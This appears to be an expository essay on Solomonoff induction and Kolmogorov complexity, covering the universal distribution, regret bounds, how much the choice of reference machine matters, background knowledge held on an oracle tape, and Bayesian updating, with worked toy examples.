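# Formalising Epistemic and Decision Principles with Solomonoff Induction and Kolmogorov Complexity

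## Programs, probability and the universal distribution

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It represents every hypothesis about a stream of data as a computer program, gives shorter programs more prior probability, and revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule as data arrive. The theory goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), and it is the best-known attempt to formalise Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The related concept of Kolmogorov complexity measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

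People have also tried to use the same tools to state other principles exactly, including principles about how to spread belief over possibilities when nothing distinguishes them, how to revise belief, when a coincidence should be explained by a common cause, what makes a forecaster's probabilities trustworthy, how to choose under uncertainty, and how observers should reason about their own place in the world. These attempts all rely on a few definitions and theorems, and most of the theorems have short proofs.

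### Sequences, machines and programs

The basic problem in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one symbol at a time. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Using only two symbols loses little generality, because a fixed code can turn text, measurements or pictures into bits.

A predictor of this sort amounts to a probability measure, a function μ that gives every finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence starts with x. The empty string has probability 1, since every sequence starts with it. Also, μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), since the bit after x must be either 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 after x is then μ(x1)/μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is always one half.

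Solomonoff's hypotheses are those that a Turing machine can generate. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a finite set of internal states and heads that read and write symbols on unlimited tapes. At each step, the current state and the symbols under the heads determine what the machine writes, which way the heads move and which state comes next. Turing machines can emulate computers of any known design, as Gács (2021) notes in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would have produced. Measuring the length of programs requires choosing one universal machine and using it throughout. This machine is called the reference machine, and it acts as a programming language.

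If someone fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin, the probability that it starts with a particular program p of |p| bits is 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves the probability. No program may be the beginning of another, because the same run of coin flips would then count twice and the probabilities could add up to more than one. Programs that meet this condition are called self-delimiting, because the machine can find where one ends without an extra marker. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives small examples. With the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the letters A, B, C and D, the stream 0111010110 can only be read as ADABC, and the probabilities sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. With the code words 10, 110, 1 and 0, the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD, and the probabilities sum to more than one. Kraft's inequality is the general rule that the probabilities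 of self-delimiting code words never sum to more than one.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because its program needs only an instruction to repeat, the number one million (about 20 bits) and a little more to mark where the number ends. No n-bit string has complexity much above n, because a program can contain the string itself; Gács gives an upper bound of n + 2 log₂ n plus a constant. Most n-bit strings have no program much shorter than n bits. By Kraft's inequality, fewer than 2^(n−10) strings have complexity below n − 10, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

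No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. One can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest that has output x so far. This gives tighter upper bounds on K(x) over time, but a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will halt.

K also depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that the values of K on U and V differ by at most c for every string. To prove this, we place an interpreter for V, written to run on U, in front of V's shortest program for x. This gives a program for x on U that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so we can take c to be the length of the longer interpreter. For a fixed pair of machines, the difference per symbol approaches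 zero as strings grow, but the choice of machines can make the difference for any given string arbitrarily large.

### The universal distribution

K suits an object that is complete. For a sequence still under way the natural device is a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its input in one direction, writes its output in one direction and never erases. More input can only extend the output, and the machine may go on printing forever. (Strictly, K needs a universal machine of the self-delimiting kind and prediction needs a universal monotone one. The name "reference machine" can stand for either.)

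Now let coin flips fill the input tape of the reference machine. The universal distribution M gives each string x the probability that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p for x.

A program p is minimal for a string x if the machine prints output beginning with x after reading all of p, but not after reading only part of it. Without this condition, a program and all its extensions would count separately. A string gets a high probability if it has one short program or a great many longer ones.

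M has a second construction, which looks more like ordinary Bayesian statistics. Any input on which a universal monotone machine prints something consists of self-delimiting code for some monotone machine T, followed by input for T. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the terms of the sum by machine. All the terms for T share the factor 2^(−length of T's code), and what is left over is the probability that T itself, on random input, prints x. So

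M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine number i prints a string starting with x, and wᵢ is 2 to the minus length of that machine's code. Each νᵢ is a hypothesis and each wᵢ its prior weight. Earlier writers knew that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that they define exactly the same class of distributions, if one sets aside the empty string.

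Different prior weights can, however, give the same predictions. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the example of a hypothesis ν that is an even blend of ν₀ and ν₁. A prior of one third on each of the three gives the same predictions as a prior of one half on ν₀ and one half on ν₁. The weights behind M also depend on convention. One convention gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that identifies it; another adds up the shares of all the programs that generate it. The resulting probabilities for strings agree to within a constant factor, but the weights on a single hypothesis can differ greatly. Anyone who quotes a hypothesis's prior probability should therefore state which convention they are using.

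### A mixture small enough to compute

Suppose that only three programs exist. Program A is 4 bits long and prints 0 forever. Program B is 9 bits long and prints 0000, then 1s forever. Program C is 3 bits long and copies whatever follows it on the random input tape, so it outputs a sequence of fair coin flips. Their prior weights are 2⁻⁴, 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻³, or 32, 1 and 64 in units of 1/512.

The data are 0000. A and B always print this string, so they keep their full weight. C prints it with probability 1/16, so its weight falls from 64 to 4.

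| Program | Weight before | Weight after 0000 | Share after 0000 | Probability of another 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (all zeros) | 32 | 32 | 86% | 1 |
| B (0000, then 1s) | 1 | 1 | 3% | 0 |
| C (fair coin) | 64 | 4 | 11% | 1/2 |

The mixture's probability of another 0 is (32 + 0 + 2)/37, or about 0.92. The random-program approach gives the same total for 0000. Three minimal inputs produce 0000: the 4 bits of A, the 9 bits of B, and the 3 bits of C followed by 0000, making 7 bits. Their probabilities add up to 2⁻⁴ + 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻⁷ = 37/512.

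C starts with two thirds of the weight and loses most of it after four symbols, because it spread its probability over all sixteen strings of that length. A and B fit the data equally well, so the ratio of 32 to 1 between them comes entirely from B's five extra bits. Later data can reverse that preference. If the fifth symbol is a 1, A is ruled out, B and C remain with weights 1 and 2, and the probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is 2/3.

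### Lost probability and normalisation

All three of those programs print forever, but many programs don't. Suppose we add an 8-bit program D, with a weight of 2 units, that prints 0000 and then either halts or keeps running without printing anything more. The mixture now gives 0000 a weight of 39 units, but its two continuations, 00000 and 00001, still have weights of 34 and 3. The other 2 units are lost probability, which is the part of a string's probability that goes to none of its continuations. The literature calls this semimeasure loss.

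Because of programs like D, M is a semimeasure and not a measure. A semimeasure only has to satisfy μ(x) ≥ μ(x0) + μ(x1), where a measure requires equality, and it may give the empty string a probability below 1. Under M, some probability is lost at every string x. Let n be the length of x. For any program that prints x and carries on, another program runs it until n bits have appeared and then stops. The extra instructions take K(n) bits plus a constant. Wood and colleagues deduce that the share of probability lost at x is at least c · 2^(−K(n)) for some constant c > 0. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger at a length with a short description, such as a large power of two, than at a typical length of similar size.

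No algorithm can pick out all the programs like D so that we can discard them. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be stuck or about to print, and a general test for this would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no machine can do. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied the probabilities that remain if one excludes by definition every program that prints only a finite string. They constructed a universal machine on which these probabilities are not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses, free to move up or down, that converges to the right values.

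Starting from a list of well-behaved hypotheses does not help either, because no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can run it and repeatedly choose as the next symbol one that it gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gives its first n symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, Levin (1971) gives as one reason for moving to a wider class that the computable measures have no universal element.

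That wider class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, those that a program can approximate from below. To approximate M(x), we run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) whenever a minimal program p for x finishes printing x. The total never falls and tends to M(x), but nobody can compute a limit on the remaining error. Monotone machines generate exactly the semimeasures in this class (again leaving out the empty string), and M is a mixture of all of them that also belongs to the class. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as first of all a formal necessity, needed for the class to have a universal element. Others have tried to give the lost probability a meaning, for instance as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can encode anything, they can encode the end of the world too.

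For someone who just wants forecasts that sum to one, there is normalisation. Set the normalised probability of the empty string to 1, and then for each string x and next symbol a let

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the example with D, the raw forecasts after 0000 are 34/39 for a 0 and 3/39 for a 1, which leaves 2/39 unassigned. Normalisation preserves their ratio and scales them to 34/37 and 3/37, the forecasts of the mixture without D. It never lowers a string's probability, so M_norm keeps every guarantee that depends on M being large enough, but M_norm can no longer be approximated from below.

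### Domination and the regret bound

Most of those guarantees rest on one inequality. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every hypothesis ν in the mixture, with weight w, and for every string x,

M(x) ≥ w · ν(x).

This inequality is called domination, and it is strong because w is a constant that does not shrink as the data grow. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses a machine that copies its input to its output to show how a distribution can fail to dominate. On random input, the machine can produce any string, so it rules nothing out. But it gives a run of n zeros probability 2⁻ⁿ, while a machine that only prints zeros gives the same run probability 1, so no positive constant w satisfies the inequality for every n. A universal predictor therefore has to give each pattern a fixed share of belief, as well as giving every string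 some probability. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the inequality for any prefix of the input, so a general-purpose program together with the bits that set its parameters also counts as a hypothesis with its own weight.

To see what domination is worth, score predictors by log loss: for each symbol, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to it. Certainty in the right symbol costs nothing, one half costs 1 bit, one tenth about 3.3 bits. Step-by-step probabilities multiply, so penalties add, and the total loss of μ on x is −log₂ μ(x). The regret of M relative to ν is the extra cumulative loss of M on the same data, and domination bounds it in one line:

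−log₂ M(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) = −log₂ (M(x)/ν(x)) ≤ −log₂ w.

If the program for ν is ℓ bits long, then w is 2^(−ℓ) and M loses at most ℓ bits more than ν over the entire sequence, however long it runs. In the mixture of A, B and C, the string 0000 has probability 37/512, a loss of about 3.8 bits against zero for program A, whose weight allows 4. (About 2.4 of those bits are there only because the three weights sum to 97/512 and not to one.)

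The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from, so the bound holds even if an opponent picks each symbol to make the predictor do badly. This result is strong but easy to overrate. If the best hypothesis takes a million bits to write down, the bound is uninformative for the first million symbols, because a constant forecast of one half would lose no more than a million bits over them. The bound also concerns only total loss, and a separate theorem covers whether M's forecasts converge to the right probabilities.

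### Where the ideas came from

According to Bédard, Solomonoff was working on induction, Andrei Kolmogorov wanted a measure of information and Gregory Chaitin wanted a definition of randomness, and the three arrived at algorithmic complexity independently within a few years. Solomonoff came first, and wrote in his paper's abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." Kolmogorov published in 1965. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's work got little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968, acknowledging that he himself had reached similar conclusions independently in 1963–64. Chaitin's papers date from the second half of the decade. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, provided the rigorous framework in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in his dissertation a year later. There Levin defined semi-computable measures as the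 output distributions of processes on random input, noted that such processes can stop after a finite output, and proved that a universal measure of this kind exists.

### Four checks for a formalised principle

One can easily name a formula after a principle and then credit the principle with whatever the formula achieves. Four questions help avoid this mistake, and Occam's razor is a good principle to apply them to first.

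1. Which mathematical object expresses the principle? For Occam's razor it is the set of weights, which halve with each additional bit of program.

2. What has someone proved about that object? Domination and the regret bound, but both hold for any positive weights, with different constants. Sterkenburg adds that the same class of distributions results if one replaces the fair coin flips on the input tape with any other computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and then program length no longer has its direct meaning. Domination does the proving, and he finds it unclear what simplicity contributes. A defender can reply that weights with a finite sum must dwindle along any infinite list of hypotheses, so some hypotheses have to come late. That is right, but it doesn't tell anyone which ones.

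3. What depends on the reference machine? Every individual weight does, and so does any verdict that one particular hypothesis is simpler than another. The invariance theorem limits the difference to a constant without making the constant small.

4. Can anyone compute it? K has computable approximations from above and M from below, in both cases with no way to tell how close they are. The forecasts themselves, ratios of two values of M, are only limit-computable.

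## Choosing the reference machine and what it already knows

To state a principle in these terms, one must first choose a reference machine, because program lengths, and therefore prior weights, depend on it. Defenders of the universal distribution have tried to show that a neutral choice exists, or that the choice hardly matters. The oldest idea of neutrality in probability theory is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that nothing distinguishes.

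### Indifference over what?

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, imagine drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. Indifference over the number of black balls gives each possible total a probability of 1/1,001. Indifference over sequences of colours makes a total of 500 about 25 times more probable than 1/1,001 and a total of 1,000 almost impossible, because an enormous number of sequences contain 500 black balls and only one contains 1,000.

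Indifference over outcomes also makes learning impossible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function f from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Suppose we find that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. That leaves 19¹⁶ functions, and f(0) takes each possible value in exactly one nineteenth of them. Someone who began with equal probabilities for all functions has therefore learned nothing about f(0). The data fit f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and fit f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19 equally well, though the second function gives f(0) = 9. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help either, because predicting the next function in a series is a problem of the same form.

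Solomonoff's approach applies indifference to programs instead. In the toy mixture from the previous section, A (4 bits) prints 0s forever, B (9 bits) prints 0000 and then 1s, and C (3 bits) copies its random input. Indifference gives all 512 nine-bit inputs the same probability. A's code begins 32 of them, B is one of them, and another four consist of C's code, then 0000, then two spare bits. So 37 of the 512 inputs print 0000, which matches the earlier figure of 37/512. The preference for short programs follows from giving inputs equal probability, because a shorter program leaves more bits free and each setting of those bits counts as another way of running it. In general, a program of k bits has 2^(ℓ−k) extensions of length ℓ, which make up a share 2^(−k) of all inputs of that length. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

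But the justification depends on the code. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, consider a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates the two fruits, indifference at each bit gives the carrot probability 1/2 and the apple and orange 1/4 each. If the code has three letters, one for each object, each object gets probability 1/3.

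*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* objects to indifference over programs for this reason, and suggests applying indifference to what theories claim about the world instead. One would divide prior probability evenly among broad theories, then divide each theory's share among its specific versions. A theory with many adjustable details has more versions, so each version gets less, which produces a preference for simplicity without counting bits. But someone has to decide what counts as a broad theory, and that decision plays the same role as the choice of code. The essay concedes, for example, that Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomies could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles.

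### Four principles that lead to the prior

Sunehag and Hutter derive Solomonoff induction from demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent watches a binary sequence that some program on the reference machine generates, and has to choose a program as its guess. Its reward depends on both the guess and the true program. They make four demands:

1. Computability: the guess must be a program for the reference machine.
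2. Rationality: the agent's choices must be consistent across all reward schemes.
3. Indifference: before any data arrive, the choice depends only on the rewards and the lengths of the programs.
4. Time consistency: if the next symbol agrees with the chosen program's output, and the rewards still concern the same symbols, the agent keeps its choice.

Probabilities follow from the demand that the agent be rational. For a fixed guess, the rewards under each possible true program form a list r = (r₁, r₂, …), which is a bet the agent can accept or refuse. Sunehag and Hutter assume that the agent may accept r exactly when it may refuse the opposite bet −r, and that sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets are acceptable. They assume that the agent may accept any bet that cannot lose and must accept any bet that wins in every case. They also assume that the rewards shrink to zero along the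 list.

It follows that there are non-negative weights pⱼ, with a finite sum, such that the agent accepts every bet for which Σ pⱼrⱼ is positive and refuses every bet for which it is negative. The acceptable bets form a cone, and so do the bets the agent may refuse. The interiors of the two cones don't overlap, so a hyperplane through the origin separates them, and the weights are its coefficients. The agent therefore acts as if it had probabilities for the programs and maximised expected reward. If the rewards need not shrink, the agent's probabilities may fail to add up correctly over infinitely many programs, unless one adds a further axiom.

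The theorem allows any weights, even zero for most programs. If the agent is indifferent between 0 and 1 at every position in the code, the weights are fixed, and each n-bit code word gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. When the code words are the programs of a universal machine, the result is the universal distribution M. Time consistency then requires the agent to drop the programs that new data contradict and keep the ratios between the remaining weights unchanged.

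Dropping any of the four principles leaves the procedure underspecified. Without indifference, for example, the agent could start from any prior. The derivation is therefore a useful account of what accepting Solomonoff induction commits someone to. But it does not help choose a reference machine, because the indifference principle refers to program lengths on that machine. The same derivation works on every universal machine and gives a different prior on each.

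### What a change of machine can do

Suppose we alter the toy machine so that A takes 11 bits and B takes 2. C still takes 3, and the data are still 0000.

| Program | Original length | Original share after 0000 | Altered length | Altered share after 0000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (all zeros) | 4 bits | 86% | 11 bits | 0.2% |
| B (0000, then 1s) | 9 bits | 3% | 2 bits | 97% |
| C (fair coin) | 3 bits | 11% | 3 bits | 3% |

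In units of 2⁻¹¹, the altered weights after 0000 are 1, 512 and 16. The probability of another 0 is (1 + 0 + 8)/529, or about 0.02, compared with 0.92 on the original machine.

No program's length changed by more than seven bits, but length is an exponent in the prior, so seven bits change a program's weight by a factor of 128. A's weight fell by that factor and B's rose by it, which turned odds of 32 to 1 for A into odds of 512 to 1 for B. In the same way, the additive constant in the invariance theorem becomes a multiplicative factor in probability. An interpreter of 100 bits would be tiny by the standards of real software, yet it allows a hypothesis's weight to differ between two machines by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

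Data can correct the altered machine's forecasts, but slowly. If the fifth symbol is a 0, B is ruled out, and the probability of a further 0 rises only to 0.56, because C now outweighs A. The altered machine's forecast passes 0.92 only after a run of eleven 0s, while the original machine gave 0.92 after four.

Ebtekar and colleagues, citing Leike and Hutter, note that universal distributions can be arbitrary on strings of any length fixed in advance. A simple construction gets as close as we like to any computable probabilities for the n-bit strings. We build a machine that first checks whether its input begins with a hundred 0s. If it does, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest. If not, it uses the rest as coin flips to print an n-bit string with the probabilities we chose. This machine is universal, since it can run every program using 100 extra bits. But random input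 begins with a hundred 0s with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the machine's forecasts for the first n symbols almost exactly match the probabilities we chose. Its regret bounds grow by 100 bits but are otherwise unchanged.

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this is a problem only for short sequences, and that predictions become independent of the machine as the data grow. That is true with probability one if the data come from a computable measure, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal distributions there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

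Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young considered predictors that put prior weights on all universal machines and mix their distributions. These mixtures form exactly the class of distributions that single universal machines generate. Someone still has to choose the weights, and any choice amounts to picking one machine.

Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective machine. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff came to regard dependence on the machine as unavoidable, and treated the choice of machine as a subjective part of one's prior information. Sterkenburg also cites Markus Müller, who tried in 2010 to isolate a machine-independent version of algorithmic probability and concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could remove the dependence completely.

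### Does simplicity do any work?

Wood and colleagues proved that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a universal mixture. By Sterkenburg's representation theorem, replacing the fair coin flips on the input tape with another suitable source leaves the class of distributions unchanged. The new source must give positive probability to all of the machine's codes for other machines.

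Suppose the input bits come from a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program consisting of ten 1s then has probability 0.35, while the two-bit program 00 has probability 0.01. Longer programs can therefore outweigh shorter ones, but every predictor obtained this way can also be obtained from a fair coin and some other universal machine. Giving more weight to shorter programs is thus one of many ways to describe these predictors.

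Sterkenburg uses the exact link between machines and priors against a popular argument for Occam's razor. According to that argument, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because universal predictors favour continuations that make the data more compressible, and Solomonoff proved that their forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is lower semicomputable. But a universal predictor is just a Bayesian mixture that gives positive weight to every such source, and any Bayesian mixture over a countable class converges if the true source is in the class. The proof works for any positive weights, whether they favour simple or complicated sources. So the argument reduces to the claim that predictors built on the assumption of a lower semicomputable source are reliable when that assumption is true.

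I find no gap in this as a criticism of the argument from reliability.

The weights still matter, because the bound on a predictor's regret is −log₂ w. For A, that bound is 4 bits on one toy machine and 11 bits on the other, and the difference could be far larger for realistic hypotheses. The theorems cannot determine which weights are right.

### The case for a natural machine

For any string, however complex, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it, but a designer would have to build the string into the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such perverse machines as a philosophical nuisance. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some machine that everyone has agreed on. A machine with a long arbitrary string built in fails this test, because its interpreter would have to contain the string. They concede that no such agreement exists,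 and that choosing the most natural machine as the agreed one would be circular.

The test excludes large biases well but small ones poorly. The altered toy machine differs from the original only in the code words for two programs, which a short interpreter can translate. It would therefore pass the test, even though it forecasts 0.02 where the original forecasts 0.92.

Their other arguments concern the prior itself, which gives a hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)). Every computable hypothesis gets a positive weight, so the prior excludes none in advance. The prior is also fairly insensitive to relabelling. If f is a computable one-to-one relabelling of the hypotheses, a program for f can be combined with a program for h to produce f(h), or with a program for f(h) to recover h. So K(h) and K(f(h)) differ by at most K(f) plus a constant, and the weights differ by a bounded factor.

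Uniform densities lack this stability. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the possible proportions of black and non-black ravens gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that most ravens are black. If they then divide the non-black ravens into white and coloured, and spread probability evenly over the possible combinations of the three proportions, the probability falls to 1/4. Under the universal prior, such a regrouping changes weights by at most a constant factor, although, as with a change of reference machine, that factor need not be small.

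### Background knowledge on an oracle tape

In 2016, Sterkenburg suggested that computability makes more sense as a limit on the predictors people can build than as an assumption about the world. Ebtekar and colleagues developed this idea in September 2026. They want a predictor that does nearly as well as any method accessible to us. They measure a method's accessibility by the length of the shortest pointer to it, given everything we already have. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command to get it, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

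We can formalise background knowledge by giving the reference machine U a second input tape, called an oracle, which holds an infinite string q. This string might contain a snapshot of the World Wide Web, including interpreters for every programming language in use. Let M_q(x) be the probability that U prints a string starting with x when q is on the oracle tape and coin flips fill the program tape. A short program can now search q for a large piece of software and run it.

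Each infinite string p defines a rival predictor μ_p, where μ_p(x) is the probability that the output starts with x when the program tape holds p and the oracle tape holds coin flips. Finite programs, padded with 0s, give all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Other choices of p give predictors that nobody could write down.

Finally, let M_pq be the distribution with both p and q on the oracle tape, their bits alternating, and define

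I(p : x | q) = log₂ (M_pq(x) / M_q(x)).

This is the number of bits of log loss on x that one would save by adding p to the background information q. Write L for total log loss. The theorem states that, for all p and q and every finite string x,

L(M_q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) − I(q : x | p) + c ≤ I(p : x | q) + c′,

where c and c′ depend only on U.

The proof uses domination twice. The regret on the left equals log₂ (μ_p(x) / M_q(x)). Some fixed piece of code s makes U swap the roles of its tapes, so that it runs the oracle tape as a program and treats the rest of the program tape as the oracle. With p on the oracle tape, the coin flips begin with s with probability 2^(−|s|), and the remaining flips then supply the random oracle in the definition of μ_p. Hence M_p(x) ≥ 2^(−|s|) · μ_p(x), and the regret is at most log₂ (M_p(x) / M_q(x)) + |s|. Now bring in M_pq:

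log₂ (M_p(x) / M_q(x)) = log₂ (M_pq(x) / M_q(x)) − log₂ (M_pq(x) / M_p(x)).

The first term on the right is I(p : x | q). The second term is I(q : x | p), up to a constant for the order in which the bits alternate. This gives the first inequality. For the second inequality, another fixed piece of code t makes U ignore q and use only p, so M_pq(x) ≥ 2^(−|t|) · M_p(x). Therefore I(q : x | p) is at least −|t|, up to the same constant, and dropping that term raises the bound by no more than a constant.

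So a rival can beat M_q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. For example, a program with next year's football results written into it would beat M_q at predicting them. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can be relied on to generate such information, so nobody can design a winning rival from what they already have. The theorem improves on older bounds that use the rival's total complexity. If p is an ordinary learning algorithm followed by endless random bits, its complexity is infinite and the older bounds are useless. But I(p : x | q) is still small, because the random bits are unrelated to x.

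The theorem limits total loss without guaranteeing any single forecast, as the toy machines show. Suppose someone using the altered machine has the original machine's interpreter in the oracle and can call it with a 3-bit pointer. The mixture then loses at most 3 bits more than the original machine's mixture on any sequence. Its forecast of another 0 after 0000 is still 0.05, because B keeps its 2-bit program. But if a 0 arrives, the next forecast is 0.83, compared with 0.56 without the interpreter. Background information can shorten the program for a good hypothesis, but it cannot remove the short program that the machine gives a bad one.

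### What the oracle leaves to choice

Someone still has to choose U. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a simple machine that people can agree on and that keeps the constants in the theorems small, with everyone's preferred languages stored in q. They also point out that building a finite q into another universal machine recovers ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. The proposal therefore stays within the class that Sterkenburg's theorem describes, and its proof still relies on domination. It adds a reason to prefer some members of the class, which is that they have low regret against the methods we could actually use. M_q is not one of those methods, since no one can compute it.

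The contents of q and their arrangement matter too, so more data is not always better. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. It would be useless as an oracle, because directions to a particular book would generally be as long as the book.

One must also decide whether to put past data in the oracle or in the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the two choices can lead to different predictions, although Rathmanner and Hutter considered them nearly equivalent in theory. Suppose the past consists of n zeros. If these are the start of the sequence, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 tends to zero as n grows. If they are in the oracle and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive number however large n is, because the predictor is now compared with its rivals on the new data alone.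 Starting afresh gives a separate regret bound for each new episode, but the bound on total regret grows with the number of episodes, so treating everything as one sequence is better for someone who cares about the total.

The theorem also holds only for log loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, an adversary who knows M_q can choose each symbol to make M_q's guess wrong. On such a sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, so M_q's regret against one of these simple predictors grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise naturally, because constructing them requires the uncomputable values of M_q. They conjecture that a bound for other losses may exist if one also counts the information that the sequence shares with a stronger oracle that can solve the halting problem for programs with access to q.

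## Updating on evidence

After someone has chosen the reference machine, learning from data takes no further choices. The probability that the string y comes next after the data x is

M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x),

which is the usual definition of conditional probability. M(x) is the total probability of the random inputs that print x, and M(xy) is the total for those among them that go on to print y. So learning x means discarding every input that doesn't print x and rescaling the rest until they add up to one.

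The mixture form gives the same result by Bayes's rule. A hypothesis νᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, and after the data x its weight is wᵢ νᵢ(x) / M(x). A program that prints one fixed sequence gives x a probability of 1 or 0, so its weight either changes only through the division by M(x) or falls to zero. A hypothesis that spreads its probability over many sequences loses weight gradually. Sterkenburg applies the rule one symbol at a time, multiplying each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the new symbol, then dividing by the sum of the results.

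In the toy mixture, program A prints 0s forever, B prints 0000 and then 1s, and C copies random bits. Their weights, in units of 1/512 and before rescaling, change as follows if the data are 00001110.

| Data so far | A | B | C | Probability that a 1 comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | 32 | 1 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 00001 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 000011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0000111 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
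| 00001110 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.50 |

The fifth symbol eliminates A and gives the forecast of 2/3 from the first section. Unlike the other two, C shrinks and never disappears, because it stands for a family of inputs, each consisting of C's three-bit code and the bits to copy. All updating works by eliminating inputs that don't match the data, including inputs in this family. There are 32 ways to fill in the first five copied bits, and only one prints 00001, so C's weight falls from 64 to 2.

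Program D prints 0000 and then nothing more, so any fifth symbol rules it out. Programs like this cause a problem in the raven example at the end of this section.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Suppose that the data come from a computable measure μ, and that a self-delimiting program of k bits computes μ. Let pₜ be the true probability that symbol number t is a 0, given the symbols before it, and let qₜ be M's normalised forecast of the same thing. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of squared errors is finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the bound as

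E Σ (qₜ − pₜ)² ≤ (k ln 2)/2 + constant,

where the sum runs over all t and the expectation is over sequences drawn from μ. For a source of 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most about 347 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs.

The proof starts from domination, which means that M(x) is at least 2^(−k) · μ(x), up to a constant factor, for every string x. So ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. The average of this logarithm over strings of length n drawn from μ is the relative entropy of μ and M, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with M instead of μ. The bound also holds for M_norm, because M_norm is never smaller than M.

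The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its symbols. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the relative entropy over n symbols is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the single forecasts. By Pinsker's inequality, each of those is at least 2(qₜ − pₜ)². For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.9, the relative entropy is about 0.51 and twice the squared error is 0.32. Twice the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Halving this gives the theorem. The bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

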